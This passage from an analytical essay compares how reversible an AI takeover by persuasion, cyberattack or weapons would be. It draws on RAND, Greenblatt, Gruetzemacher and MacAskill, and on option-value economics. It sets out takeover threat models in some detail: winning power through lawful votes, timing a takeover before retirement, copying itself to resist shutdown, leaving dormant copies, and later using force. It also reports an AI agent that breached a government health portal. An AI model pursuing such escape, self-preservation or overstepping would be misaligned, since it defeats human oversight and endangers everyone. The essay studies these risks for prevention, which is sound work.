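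The fourth step of the AI-enforced constitution is a partial reply. An AI can keep an exact copy of its original self to check on its successors, which a firm can't do with its founders. Hanson's point about software still partly applies. Old programs often fail because their environment has changed, and an AI from 2030 might similarly misjudge a successor dealing with the world of 2130.

A takeover could be permanent even if the AI's values changed, though. If they drifted every century, and each new version wanted something its predecessor would have hated, people would still not be in charge. A later version might decide to hand power back, but drift alone gives it no particular reason to. Hanson's objection is strong against the claim that one set of values could rule for a billion years, but much weaker against the claim that humanity could permanently lose control.

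The same reply applies to a prediction in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), which argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term because no regime can threaten or punish an autonomous AI agent. An AI ruler might well lose power to another AI, but people could still get none of that power.

Hanson argues that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between values could itself freeze those values, which he sees as a greater danger than the competition. This worry is more pressing if an AI could take over by persuasion. An AI that had to persuade two hundred governments might fail with some of them, but if one world regulator controlled all advanced AI, the AI would have to persuade only that regulator.

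Supporters of the lock-in thesis admit it needs more work. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

No regime has ever escaped change, which is a more general reason to doubt that a takeover would become permanent. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in one slot. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced foreign rivals and new inventions, and technology might remove each of these sources of change. His reply shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it provides no evidence about when change would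 stop.

Goldstein and Salib compare such predictions with those of Karl Marx. He identified real pressures in early industrial economies, such as falling wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward to a crisis. Democracies responded by creating welfare states and spreading political power more widely, in ways nobody could have predicted. This is a good warning against extending trends in a straight line. But the workers who won those reforms had power because factories needed their labor and politicians needed their votes. Strikes and votes would not work as they did then if an AI had automated the factories and won over the voters.

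Hungary is a more recent test. In August 2025, MacAskill listed it among the countries whose leaders had entrenched their power. On 12 April 2026, Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán after 16 years. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) calls the result a rejection of the most entrenched political system in the European Union. The opposition party Tisza won 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, five more than it needed to amend the constitution, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). The broadcaster DW counts the country's distorted electoral laws among the reasons for the result, because this time they worked against Orbán. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, the majority makes possible a lawful overhaul of the institutions his party built.

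The result supports the second premise, because voters removed a ruler who had entrenched himself through laws and institutions. But removing Orbán took sixteen years, and his opponents lost three elections before they won the fourth. An AI with even the slow 5% yearly chance of lock-in from the earlier example would have had a 56% chance of achieving it in that time. Orbán also conceded defeat on a count carried out by human officials, a part of the process that an AI-enforced constitution is designed to replace.

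### How long the correction window lasts

How long the takeover stays reversible depends mainly on how much the AI still needs people when it wins power. The durations in this table are rough guesses.

| When the AI wins power | What it still has to do | Correction window |
|---|---|---|
| People staff the army, the police, the power stations and the data centres | Build machines to replace them | Years, perhaps decades |
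| Machines do most of this work under human command | Take over the command, by law or by a software update | Months |
| The machines already take orders from the AI, and copies of it run in many countries | Almost nothing | Days, or none |

In the example, the parliaments give the assistant legal control of policing and defence, but human soldiers still carry out its decisions, so the example belongs in the first row. The window then lasts about as long as it takes to build a robot army. MacAskill expects AGI to compress decades of technological development into years, which would make the window considerably shorter. He suggests slowing that development to give human institutions more time to react.

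The AI also has some choice about when to take power. As a popular adviser, it could spend several years recommending that governments automate their armed forces, always under human command, and ask for command only once the machines were in place. Each recommendation might be good advice, and a government that refused could fall behind its rivals. The vote that gave the AI power would come near the end of the process, and people would have only months to undo it.

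Waiting is risky for the AI, however. An audit might expose it, a rival system might take power first, or its developer might retire it. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for only 451 days. An AI that expects its developer to replace it that soon may have to take power while soldiers are still human, which would leave people years to take power back.

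## Whether takeover by weapons or cyberattack is harder to reverse

The argument's third premise is that power won by weapons or sabotage rests on deaths and destruction, which people often cannot undo. In a takeover, people can lose their lives, their physical capital (such as power stations and laboratories), control of their machines, or their willingness to resist. Deaths are permanent, although a population can regrow over several generations. Engineers can replace a power station in a few years. People may regain control of a computer system in an afternoon, or they may never regain it. Willingness to resist can return on its own, as the fading effects of AI persuasion suggest.

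By this measure, takeover by weapons looks hardest to reverse and persuasion-led takeover easiest. But to recover, people have to regain control and most of their prospects, which takes some combination of enough people, equipment and will, and each route leaves them short of something different.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

The premise is strongest if a kinetic takeover would leave no survivors, because humanity cannot recover from extinction. The American research organisation RAND published a study in May 2025 of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. The three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They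 asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change.

They don't think nuclear weapons could kill all humans. Even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, there would be too few to hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

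Pathogens are a more plausible threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably be close to 100% lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. The RAND team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

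Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a "true extinction threat" that might falsify its hypothesis, though it was unclear how AI would help cause it.

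Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. Even a physical attack extreme enough to cause extinction would therefore require persuasion.

These findings suggest that a kinetic takeover is less likely to end in immediate extinction, at least by the means the team considered, but they don't show that people would regain power. An AI could take over without first killing everyone in the most isolated villages, and it could still kill them later. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that there is "no hurry" because an AI that had secured control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

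### How many people a takeover would kill

How many people would die if a misaligned AI took over is a different question. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. His reasoning is more useful here than his estimates because it separates deaths during a takeover from deaths afterwards.

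The largest danger Greenblatt identifies is industrial expansion. An AI with effectively all power might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart for materials, and if it had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die. But he thinks sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even slight concern for humans, or the prospect of a reward from another civilisation that cared about them, might be enough for the AI to keep them alive.

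He puts the chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to save people at about 85%. That motive might still not save them if the AI were very impatient, if several AIs were locked in an industrial race, or if the AI never acted on it. Allowing for these possibilities, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction.

Greenblatt adds perhaps 4% for an AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He counts it as death if an AI rewires people's brains against their will to make them approve of it. Leaving aside worlds where industrial expansion causes extinction, he adds about 5% for the takeover itself, including killing to hold on to power, and expects it to kill about a quarter of people on average. A weaker AI might kill more, because it would have a harder time winning otherwise, but it might also spare people to keep human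 allies for a while.

Only about a fifth of the extinction risk in this breakdown comes from taking and holding power. Most of the rest depends on what the AI does with its power, so it applies as much to the assistant that won over the parliaments as to an AI that released a virus. How the AI takes power has more effect on the number of deaths short of extinction, because an AI that rules by consent can take over without killing anyone.

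A reader who commented on the notes gives at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about humans even a little. By Greenblatt's reasoning, that would push the risk of extinction above 85% whichever route the AI took to power, unless people removed it before its expansion killed them. This disagreement therefore affects how bad a takeover would be much more than how the routes compare.

### Survivors who still oppose the AI

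Suppose a virus does kill 99.99% of people, leaving about a thousand in a city of ten million. Once the survivors know that an AI released it, they will want to remove the AI, unlike the contented voters in the persuasion-led example. But they can't do much, because they have to find one another without working phones, feed themselves, and then attack data centres that robots defend.

Reviving the species is also easier than regaining control. Spanish forces captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, and epidemics killed a large part of the Andean population in the decades around the conquest. Inca resistance lasted until 1572. The Inca state was never restored, even though the population eventually recovered.

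The survivors' prospects depend heavily on whether the AI also survives. According to the RAND passages in The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI that killed most of its maintainers would then destroy itself. The survivors would regain control amid ruins and after enormous losses, and RAND warns that so small a population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

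An AI that still needs workers might take over by killing a few thousand people and threatening to kill the rest. It would then rule billions of people who hated it, including those who ran its power stations. They could sabotage it, or wait for a chance to disable whatever it was threatening them with. Fear might keep them obedient for a long time, but this takeover could still be easier to undo than one won by persuasion, because people would already want to undo it.

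The routes therefore seem different partly because the two examples imagine takeover happening at different times. In the persuasion example, human soldiers still carry out the AI's orders, while in the kinetic example, robots already keep the data centres running. If the persuasive AI had those robots, the window for correcting its takeover would shrink to days or months. Without them, the violent AI would still need people to run the data centres, so it couldn't kill most of the population. If both AIs can manage without people, the kinetic route is still worse, since mass death removes potential opponents at once, but the gap is narrower than the two examples suggest.

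### Whether something else would replace humanity

The contrast between the routes also assumes that extinction destroys the whole value of the future. MacAskill questions this in his essay for Forethought. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop intelligence and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth stays habitable. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

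Taking both chances as exactly 50%, the region stays empty only if both possibilities fail:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

In MacAskill's example, if the replacement civilisations would be as good on average as ours, extinction loses only a quarter of the value that seemed to be at stake. The loss also depends on the cause of extinction. A virus that infects only humans would leave other mammals to evolve, but heating the planet until no mammal could live on it might leave only aliens to replace us, and then half the value would be lost.

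This could change the ranking a lot. In the earlier comparison of two invented routes, the kinetic route had an expected loss of 1.9%. If every failure to recover meant extinction and left room for a replacement, that loss would fall to about 0.5%. Persuasion, which had a 5% chance of happening, would then need a recovery probability of just over 90%, instead of 62%, to rank below the kinetic route.

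But that calculation works only if the AI dies along with its victims. MacAskill thinks an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own growing civilisation. A new species would have little chance to evolve on an Earth that the AI was using, and aliens would find the region occupied. The size of the loss would then depend on the value of the AI's civilisation, as it would after a persuasion-led takeover that became permanent.

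So the possibility that another species eventually replaces humanity weakens the contrast mainly when the AI destroys the infrastructure it runs on. For someone who cares only about the total value of the far future, that kind of extinction might even be better than permanent rule by an AI whose civilisation is worthless. But a successor species wouldn't bring back anyone who died or make humanity more likely to recover.

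### What people can restore after a cyberattack

A takeover by cyberattack leaves most people alive and most of them opposed to the AI, and much of what it damages can be replaced. In 2017 malware crippled the network of the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The company had lost nearly every copy of one essential set of records, but a copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. People can restore data if they have a clean copy that the attacker couldn't reach. Replacing damaged generators and transformers takes longer, and stolen secrets can't be made secret again.

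The malware that hit Maersk couldn't adapt to the engineers' repairs. After an AI takeover, though, people would have to restore their systems while an adversary was still trying to stop them, possibly with copies of itself on machines they didn't know about. That resistance would be much harder to overcome than the damage itself. Vox notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, so there is no single machine to unplug. An AI trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself even more widely, and stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

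Gruetzemacher divides the response into two stages. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it depends on. Neutralisation then removes the AI, so that people can safely turn everything back on. Gruetzemacher's three classes of incident reflect how much infrastructure people would have to restrict during containment.

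| Class | What containment involves | Likely cost of containment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating a system, at most disrupting one data centre | Small, though the AI may already have done serious damage |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power and production | Loss of food, water and medical care, possibly for billions of people |

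People should generally use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. A Class 2 shutdown therefore makes sense only against something close to the permanent loss of human control. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes adversarial incidents from accidental ones, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents because the problem stops when the systems disconnect. Against an adversary, people would have to escalate in steps and hold each restriction until they were confident the threat was gone.

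It would be hard to be confident that an adversarial AI was gone. It might leave dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices, ready to restart when people lifted the restrictions, and the restarted AI could learn from its first failure. Gruetzemacher suggests that the surest remedy is to keep some of the restrictions indefinitely or replace the infrastructure altogether, though people would be tempted to switch the old machines back on.

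Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers other drastic options: a global internet shutdown, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and specialised AI tools. One tool would hunt down the rogue AI, and another would copy itself across computers to compete with it for resources. As Gruetzemacher notes, the tool hunting the rogue AI might need to be just as unconstrained, so people could end up with two systems to worry about.

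A policy exercise suggests that governments are poorly prepared for this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that responding effectively to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far, and they asked for backup systems, secure communications and an advance plan. The sessions show what informed people would want in such a crisis, but they don't show how a real one would end.

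Because containment is so damaging, a good chance of recovery doesn't necessarily make a cyber takeover less serious. Suppose people undo one 80% of the time, but the shutdowns and their aftermath destroy a fifth of the future's value, which is possible if we count only the next century. By the earlier formula, such a takeover destroys 36% of that value in expectation. A persuasion-led takeover with a 67% chance of recovery and no lasting damage after recovery destroys 33%.

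### Intrusions that nobody notices

A cyberattack may be no easier to notice than persuasion, because an AI preparing a takeover could break into many systems without disrupting them. A small real case shows how long an intrusion can go unreported. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes documents showing that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal on June 19, 2026. (The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had earlier given the date as July 18.) OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, but it didn't notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10, 83 days after the breach.

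The agent accessed public and non-public files but no individual's medical data, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. But Australian security agencies hadn't detected the breach before OpenAI reported it, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) lists that failure among the subjects of the government's inquiry.

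An agent overstepping while researching medical spending is far less serious than an AI taking over a country. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The Medicare case illustrates only that people can be slow to notice or disclose an intrusion, as they can be with a campaign of persuasion. The company that made the agent found the breach and reported it, but a misaligned AI's developer might not find one that the AI was trying to hide.

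### When the routes combine

An AI could start a takeover by one method and finish it by another. In one of RAND's nuclear scenarios, an AI uses political messages or false technical data to deceive officials into using nuclear weapons. The weapons cause the deaths, although the AI's method is persuasion. A contained AI might persuade its keepers to release it. The assistant in the parliaments example could win power legally, wait for robots, and then kill anyone who tried to remove it.

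The last of these most weakens the idea that power won by persuasion is safer. Existential Risk Observatory argues that a ruler in control of a population can easily kill it, even with low technology, as past genocides show. An AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build a weapon under a false pretext. People might be killed before their beliefs could change back.

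The lock-in rate for persuasion should therefore include the chance that the AI later turns to force. Leaving out even a small chance can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example with slow lock-in, people recover from 67% of persuasion-led takeovers and 5% of kinetic ones. If 8% of the persuasion-led takeovers turned violent early on, and people recovered from only 5% of those, the overall chance of recovering from a persuasion-led takeover would fall to about 62%, the level at which the two routes are equally bad.

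Defences against one route to takeover can also push an AI towards another. Gruetzemacher draws on RAND work proposing security measures based on physical and mathematical limits, which even a superintelligent AI could not get around. If these measures blocked its most dependable attacks, the AI would have to use less certain ones, such as persuading people. This helps if persuasion often fails. But if it succeeds, the AI might persuade people to remove the controls that blocked the other routes.

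Whether a takeover can be reversed thus depends more on the situation afterwards than on how the AI took over. People's chances depend on how many of them are alive, whether they want the AI gone, whether it still needs them, and whether they can shut it down without ruining themselves. The method of takeover is some evidence about these conditions, and it supports the third premise if an AI that can maintain itself causes mass death. It is much weaker evidence if the AI uses a cyberattack, or uses violence while it still depends on human workers.

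The table compares typical takeovers in which the AI keeps to one route.

| | Persuasion-led | Cyber | Kinetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually years | Hours to weeks, perhaps after months of hidden preparation | Days to months |
| Visibility | Low, since people may see only good advice and lawful votes | Low during preparation and high once systems fail, though the culprit may be unclear | High, though a pandemic could look natural at first |
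| Damage | Mainly to people's willingness to resist | Mainly to control of systems, with further harm from containment | Mainly to lives, often with physical capital |
| Remaining opposition | Weak at first, with most people alive | Strong, with most people alive | Strong among survivors, who may be few |
| Likely obstacle to recovery | People don't want the AI gone until it no longer needs them | People can't find every copy, or can't bear the cost of shutting down what it runs on | Too few people remain to defeat an AI that can maintain itself |

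## What option value adds, and when it disappears

A persuasion-led takeover leaves most people alive, and for a while they may still be able to decide whether the AI should stay in power. Someone who gives this kind of takeover lower priority could count that ability as a benefit in itself. Nobody knows how rule by an AI would turn out, so an outcome that lets people find out and then choose seems better than one that settles the matter at once. Economists call this advantage option value, and they have worked out fairly precisely when it exists.

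### Preserving or developing a valley

The theory comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered how to choose between preserving a piece of land and developing it. A planner who preserves the land can develop it later, but development can't be undone. If she expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an advantage that a comparison of average payoffs leaves out. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

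Suppose an official has to decide whether to flood a valley for a reservoir worth 10. The intact valley is worth 16 if a rare plant there yields a drug, and 0 if it doesn't. The odds are even, so the intact valley is worth 8 on average. If the official will never know more than this, she should flood it.

Now suppose she can wait a year for tests on the plant, at a cost of 2. If the plant works, she keeps the valley and gets 16. If it doesn't, she floods the valley and gets 10. Waiting therefore pays

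0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 11

which beats the 10 she would get by flooding it now. She does better because she can take the 16 when it is there and fall back on the 10 when it isn't.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the expected payoff from choosing after one has learned the truth, minus the best expected payoff from choosing beforehand:

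option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E means the expected value. In the example, the first term is 13 and the second is 10, so the option value is 3. Option value can't be negative, because someone who learns the truth can still do whatever she would have done otherwise. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the official cares only about her average payoff.

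Waiting for information worth 3 is worthwhile if the delay loses 2 in value, but not if it loses 4. Economists have used "option value" for both the value of learning, which is 3 here, and the net value of waiting, which is 1 in the first case. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two are related.

The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If tests on the plant could never give an answer, the official would gain nothing by waiting for them. Even when all three hold, flexibility isn't always best. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

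### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He proposes that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size or likelihood should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He separately proposes that they take special precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic. A harm can meet one test without the other. Losing an obscure orchid species is irreversible but not catastrophic, while an AI's control of every parliament could be catastrophic even if people could still end it.

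In the valley, the official keeps her options open by holding back. Climate change is different, because greenhouse gases accumulate while governments wait for better evidence, and some stay in the air for centuries. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) calls the alternative "act, then learn", which means spending money on precautions now so that later generations have a choice. AI takeover is more like climate change. A government that waits for proof that an AI can build a lethal virus doesn't keep its options open, because AI development continues in the meantime.

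Sunstein also observes that all losses are irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Besides the loss of option value, environmentalists often mean the loss of something that differs in kind from anything that could replace it, such as a species. Human extinction would be a loss of this kind even if another species later rebuilt civilisation, but losing forty years of self-government might be one too. Sunstein doesn't think this second conception of irreversibility recommends any particular policy, so it can't settle which takeover route to guard against first.

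### When someone manipulates the chooser

The official's 11 depends on her reading the test results correctly. Suppose someone interferes with her judgement, so that she reads them correctly with probability q and trusts her reading either way.

| Plant | Her reading | Chance | What she does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Right | 0.5 × q | Keeps the valley | 16 |
| Useful | Wrong | 0.5 × (1 − q) | Floods it | 10 |
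| Useless | Right | 0.5 × q | Floods it | 10 |
| Useless | Wrong | 0.5 × (1 − q) | Keeps the valley | 0 |

Weighting each payoff by its probability and subtracting the loss from waiting gives 3 + 8q. That beats 10 only if q is above 0.875, so she has to be right more than seven times in eight. If her reading is no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth 7, and she would have done better to flood the valley without tests.

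This seems to contradict the rule that option value is never negative. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) restates a similar rule, that in the classical model persuasion can't lower a person's expected payoff, because she can always ignore the message. The paper extends the result to people with one form of bias. But the classical argument depends on her knowing how far to trust what she hears. If the official knew that q was 0.5, she would ignore her reading, flood the valley and lose only the 2 she had paid. If she knew that q was 0.1, she could do the opposite of what her reading suggested and be right nine times in ten. The manipulated official loses more because she doesn't know that anything is wrong with her reading.

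*The benefits of being misinformed* (Roel and Staab, 2021) finds the same pattern in a more general model. Misreading information makes it less valuable to everyone, but people who are unaware of the problem tend to do worse than people who allow for it. A second mistake can help the unaware. An official who was convinced, without grounds, that the plant is useless would flood the valley at once and get 10 instead of 7. Voters who are stubbornly prejudiced against AI advice might be protected in a similar way, though they would also miss good advice.

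A persuasive AI would push people's errors in the direction that suited it. Suppose a candidate proposes giving the assistant power for a trial period, on the grounds that parliament can always take it back. Human government is worth 10, the assistant's rule will prove to be worth 16 or 0 with equal odds, and the trial costs 2. These are the valley's numbers again, so an honest trial is worth 11. But the assistant makes its rule look good whether it is or not. People therefore always keep a good assistant, and they end a bad one's rule with some probability b. The trial is now worth

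0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 × b − 2 = 6 + 5b

and it beats human government only if b is above 80%.

To end a bad assistant's rule, people have to recognise that it is bad and then be able to remove it. If they have a 90% chance of recognising it and, once they have, an 85% chance of being able to remove it, b is only 76.5% and they should have refused the trial. If they would never end its rule, the trial is worth 6. They would in effect have committed themselves to the assistant, which is worth 8 on average, and given up 2 for a choice they would never use. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes this danger more generally: AI may "preserve the outward signs of choice" while weakening people's capacity to choose.

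### What option value adds to the ranking

Option value gives a good reason to guard first against takeovers that end all choice. If a virus leaves no survivors, nobody can learn anything or change course. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require us to know now which future would be best. But it supports preventing extinction, which doesn't always mean ranking weapons above persuasion, since a violent AI may still need people and one that won power by persuasion may not.

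The recovery probability r already includes the chance that people undo a persuasion-led takeover, so subtracting a bonus for option value from the expected loss would count that chance twice. Option value adds something new only if people might learn that undoing the takeover would be wrong. The simple formula rules this out because it assigns zero value to life under the AI. If the AI's rule could turn out to be good, people who could judge it well would keep it if it was good and end it otherwise, and the expected loss would be smaller than the formula implies.

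Rule won by persuasion keeps its option value only while people can still learn, judge and act. The experiments on AI persuasion give some reason to doubt that people could judge well while the AI was still talking to them. For people to be able to act, a well-founded complaint has to be able to change what the institution does. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep control over the AI they use, says this requires a way to record the evidence, access to someone with authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry out the decision. An advisory panel is not enough if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts.

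The review uses "retained option value" to mean the practical ability to change course after committing resources, for instance by switching to another supplier or going back to a simpler process. Keeping that ability costs money. For example, a finance ministry could employ a small team to draft a complete budget every year without the assistant, then discard it. The expense would look wasteful until parliament wanted to stop using the assistant.

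People can also lose the ability to change course even if nobody manipulates them. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models that ability as a stock that people renew by exploring and diagnosing problems for themselves. As AI takes over more of this work, the stock shrinks gradually until it passes a threshold and collapses. It can then stay low even if people return to using less AI. The paper recommends protected practice, which would mean setting aside some work for people to do without AI. The model is theoretical, so it shows how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. If the model is right, a country might switch off its AI assistants and still be unable to govern itself well.

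### Whether humanity's survival has option value

Effective altruists have had a similar dispute about extinction. Someone unsure whether humanity's future will be good on balance might still want to prevent extinction because it is irreversible, whereas survivors can learn more and choose to end things later if they go badly. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, replies that people in a terrible future are unlikely to have both the motivation and the ability to end it. If they had both, it is hard to see why their future would be so terrible. The post is mainly about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

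Suppose the future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, for an average of 20. If people ended every bad future before it did any harm, the average would rise to 60. If they ended only one in ten, it would rise to 24. The option to stop would then add 4 instead of 40, because people willing to use it would mostly live in good futures, where it isn't needed.

The post quotes several writers who make versions of this point. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, who would make worse decisions than we would now. Lukas Gloor argues that if careful altruists end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. He worries more about things going wrong by accident and becoming irreversible.

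Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, partly because our descendants will know more than we do and may find considerations that completely change our conclusions. He also thinks that some risk of terrible outcomes would remain to be reduced after long reflection. One commenter on the post was more pessimistic, even about futures in which humans stay in control and reflect carefully, because many people hold values the commenter finds horrifying, such as a wish for harsh retribution. The commenter thinks the argument works best when you are the one whose options stay open.

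Another reader rightly complained that the post's title would lead people to think that keeping options open never works, when the post is about only one use of the idea, the case for preventing extinction. The post concludes that some effort should go into improving the futures in which humanity survives, and doesn't suggest making extinction more likely. In the EA Forum's *Discussion Thread* (2025) on how to divide effort between preventing extinction and improving the future, one participant likewise thought survival was good but "not robustly so", and that improving the future was a safer choice if it was tractable.

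The objection applies directly to a persuasion-led takeover, because the future decision-makers would be people whose opinions the AI had spent years shaping. They could be kind and public-spirited and still decide badly. An AI with no interest in human welfare might have persuaded them that it was the kindest ruler they could have. For anyone who thinks such a future could be worse than extinction, a small chance that people would end it is a weak reason to rank it as the lesser danger.

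### Proposals for keeping options open

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests several ways to avoid forcing civilisation down one path too early. He warns that he hasn't examined the ideas in depth and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

His first aim is to prevent autocracy after AGI. Developers could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, and engineers could build communication tools that are hard to censor. MacAskill also wants citizens to have superintelligent advisers that can tell them how to keep power widely spread. Such advisers could make people much better at judging an AI government, but if most citizens relied on the same misaligned one, their reliance would create the conditions for the assistant's takeover. The reason for buying military AI from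 several suppliers therefore applies to advisers too.

A second proposal is to delay large-scale use of resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that used those resources first could outgrow all the others without fighting them. States could agree now on limits that would take effect later, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Without such limits, an AI that had won power by persuasion could ask voters for permission to expand into space, and soon have more resources than they could ever control.

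MacAskill also wants to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The two main obstacles he sees are that the US and China would each be tempted to race ahead if the other slowed down, and that laws can't easily restrain progress in software. He is more hopeful about cooperation because leaders in both countries would probably be alarmed by an economy that doubled every six months, and because spying would make a secret race hard to hide. One of his milder suggestions, requiring people to supervise robots' work, could also lengthen the correction window, since an AI would need those people for longer.

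Economic theory gives some support to going slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. But some harms appear only when people use a system, so slow adoption can also slow learning. That favours faster adoption if people can easily withdraw the system, but a persuasive AI could make withdrawal difficult.

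Setting expiry dates for major new laws and institutions is the proposal that best fits persuasion. MacAskill calls this an explicitly temporary commitment. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the US to join. MacAskill thinks the approach especially suits questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as what rights AIs should have or how to govern a project to build AGI.

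A shorter term gives an AI less time to make its rule permanent before the law comes up for renewal. If the AI has a 5% chance of doing so each year, the chance that it succeeds before the first renewal is about 62% with a 19-year term, the length Jefferson favoured, and about 10% with a two-year term. MacAskill also suggests measuring the term by the amount of computation AI systems have done, so that a law would expire sooner if AI development sped up.

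## How AI companies and regulators use reversibility to rank manipulation

Several AI companies publish documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that list the dangerous abilities they look for in their most capable models and how they will respond if they find one. In practice, these documents set priorities. Companies regularly test for the listed abilities, and finding one can delay a release. Other teams may still work on an ability that isn't listed, but finding it in a model doesn't automatically delay the release.

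Some of the frameworks, and some of the laws that now back them, consider whether people could undo the harm. They differ in how they do this, and manipulation has moved up or down their rankings as a result.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's 2023 framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN), model autonomy, and persuasion. It graded each from low to critical. The persuasion grade depended on how good a human persuader the model could match, because a model can produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost.

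| Level | What the model's persuasion compares with |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | An opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical stranger |
| High | A person who can change the course of a whole country |
| Critical | No human equivalent: the model can get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest |

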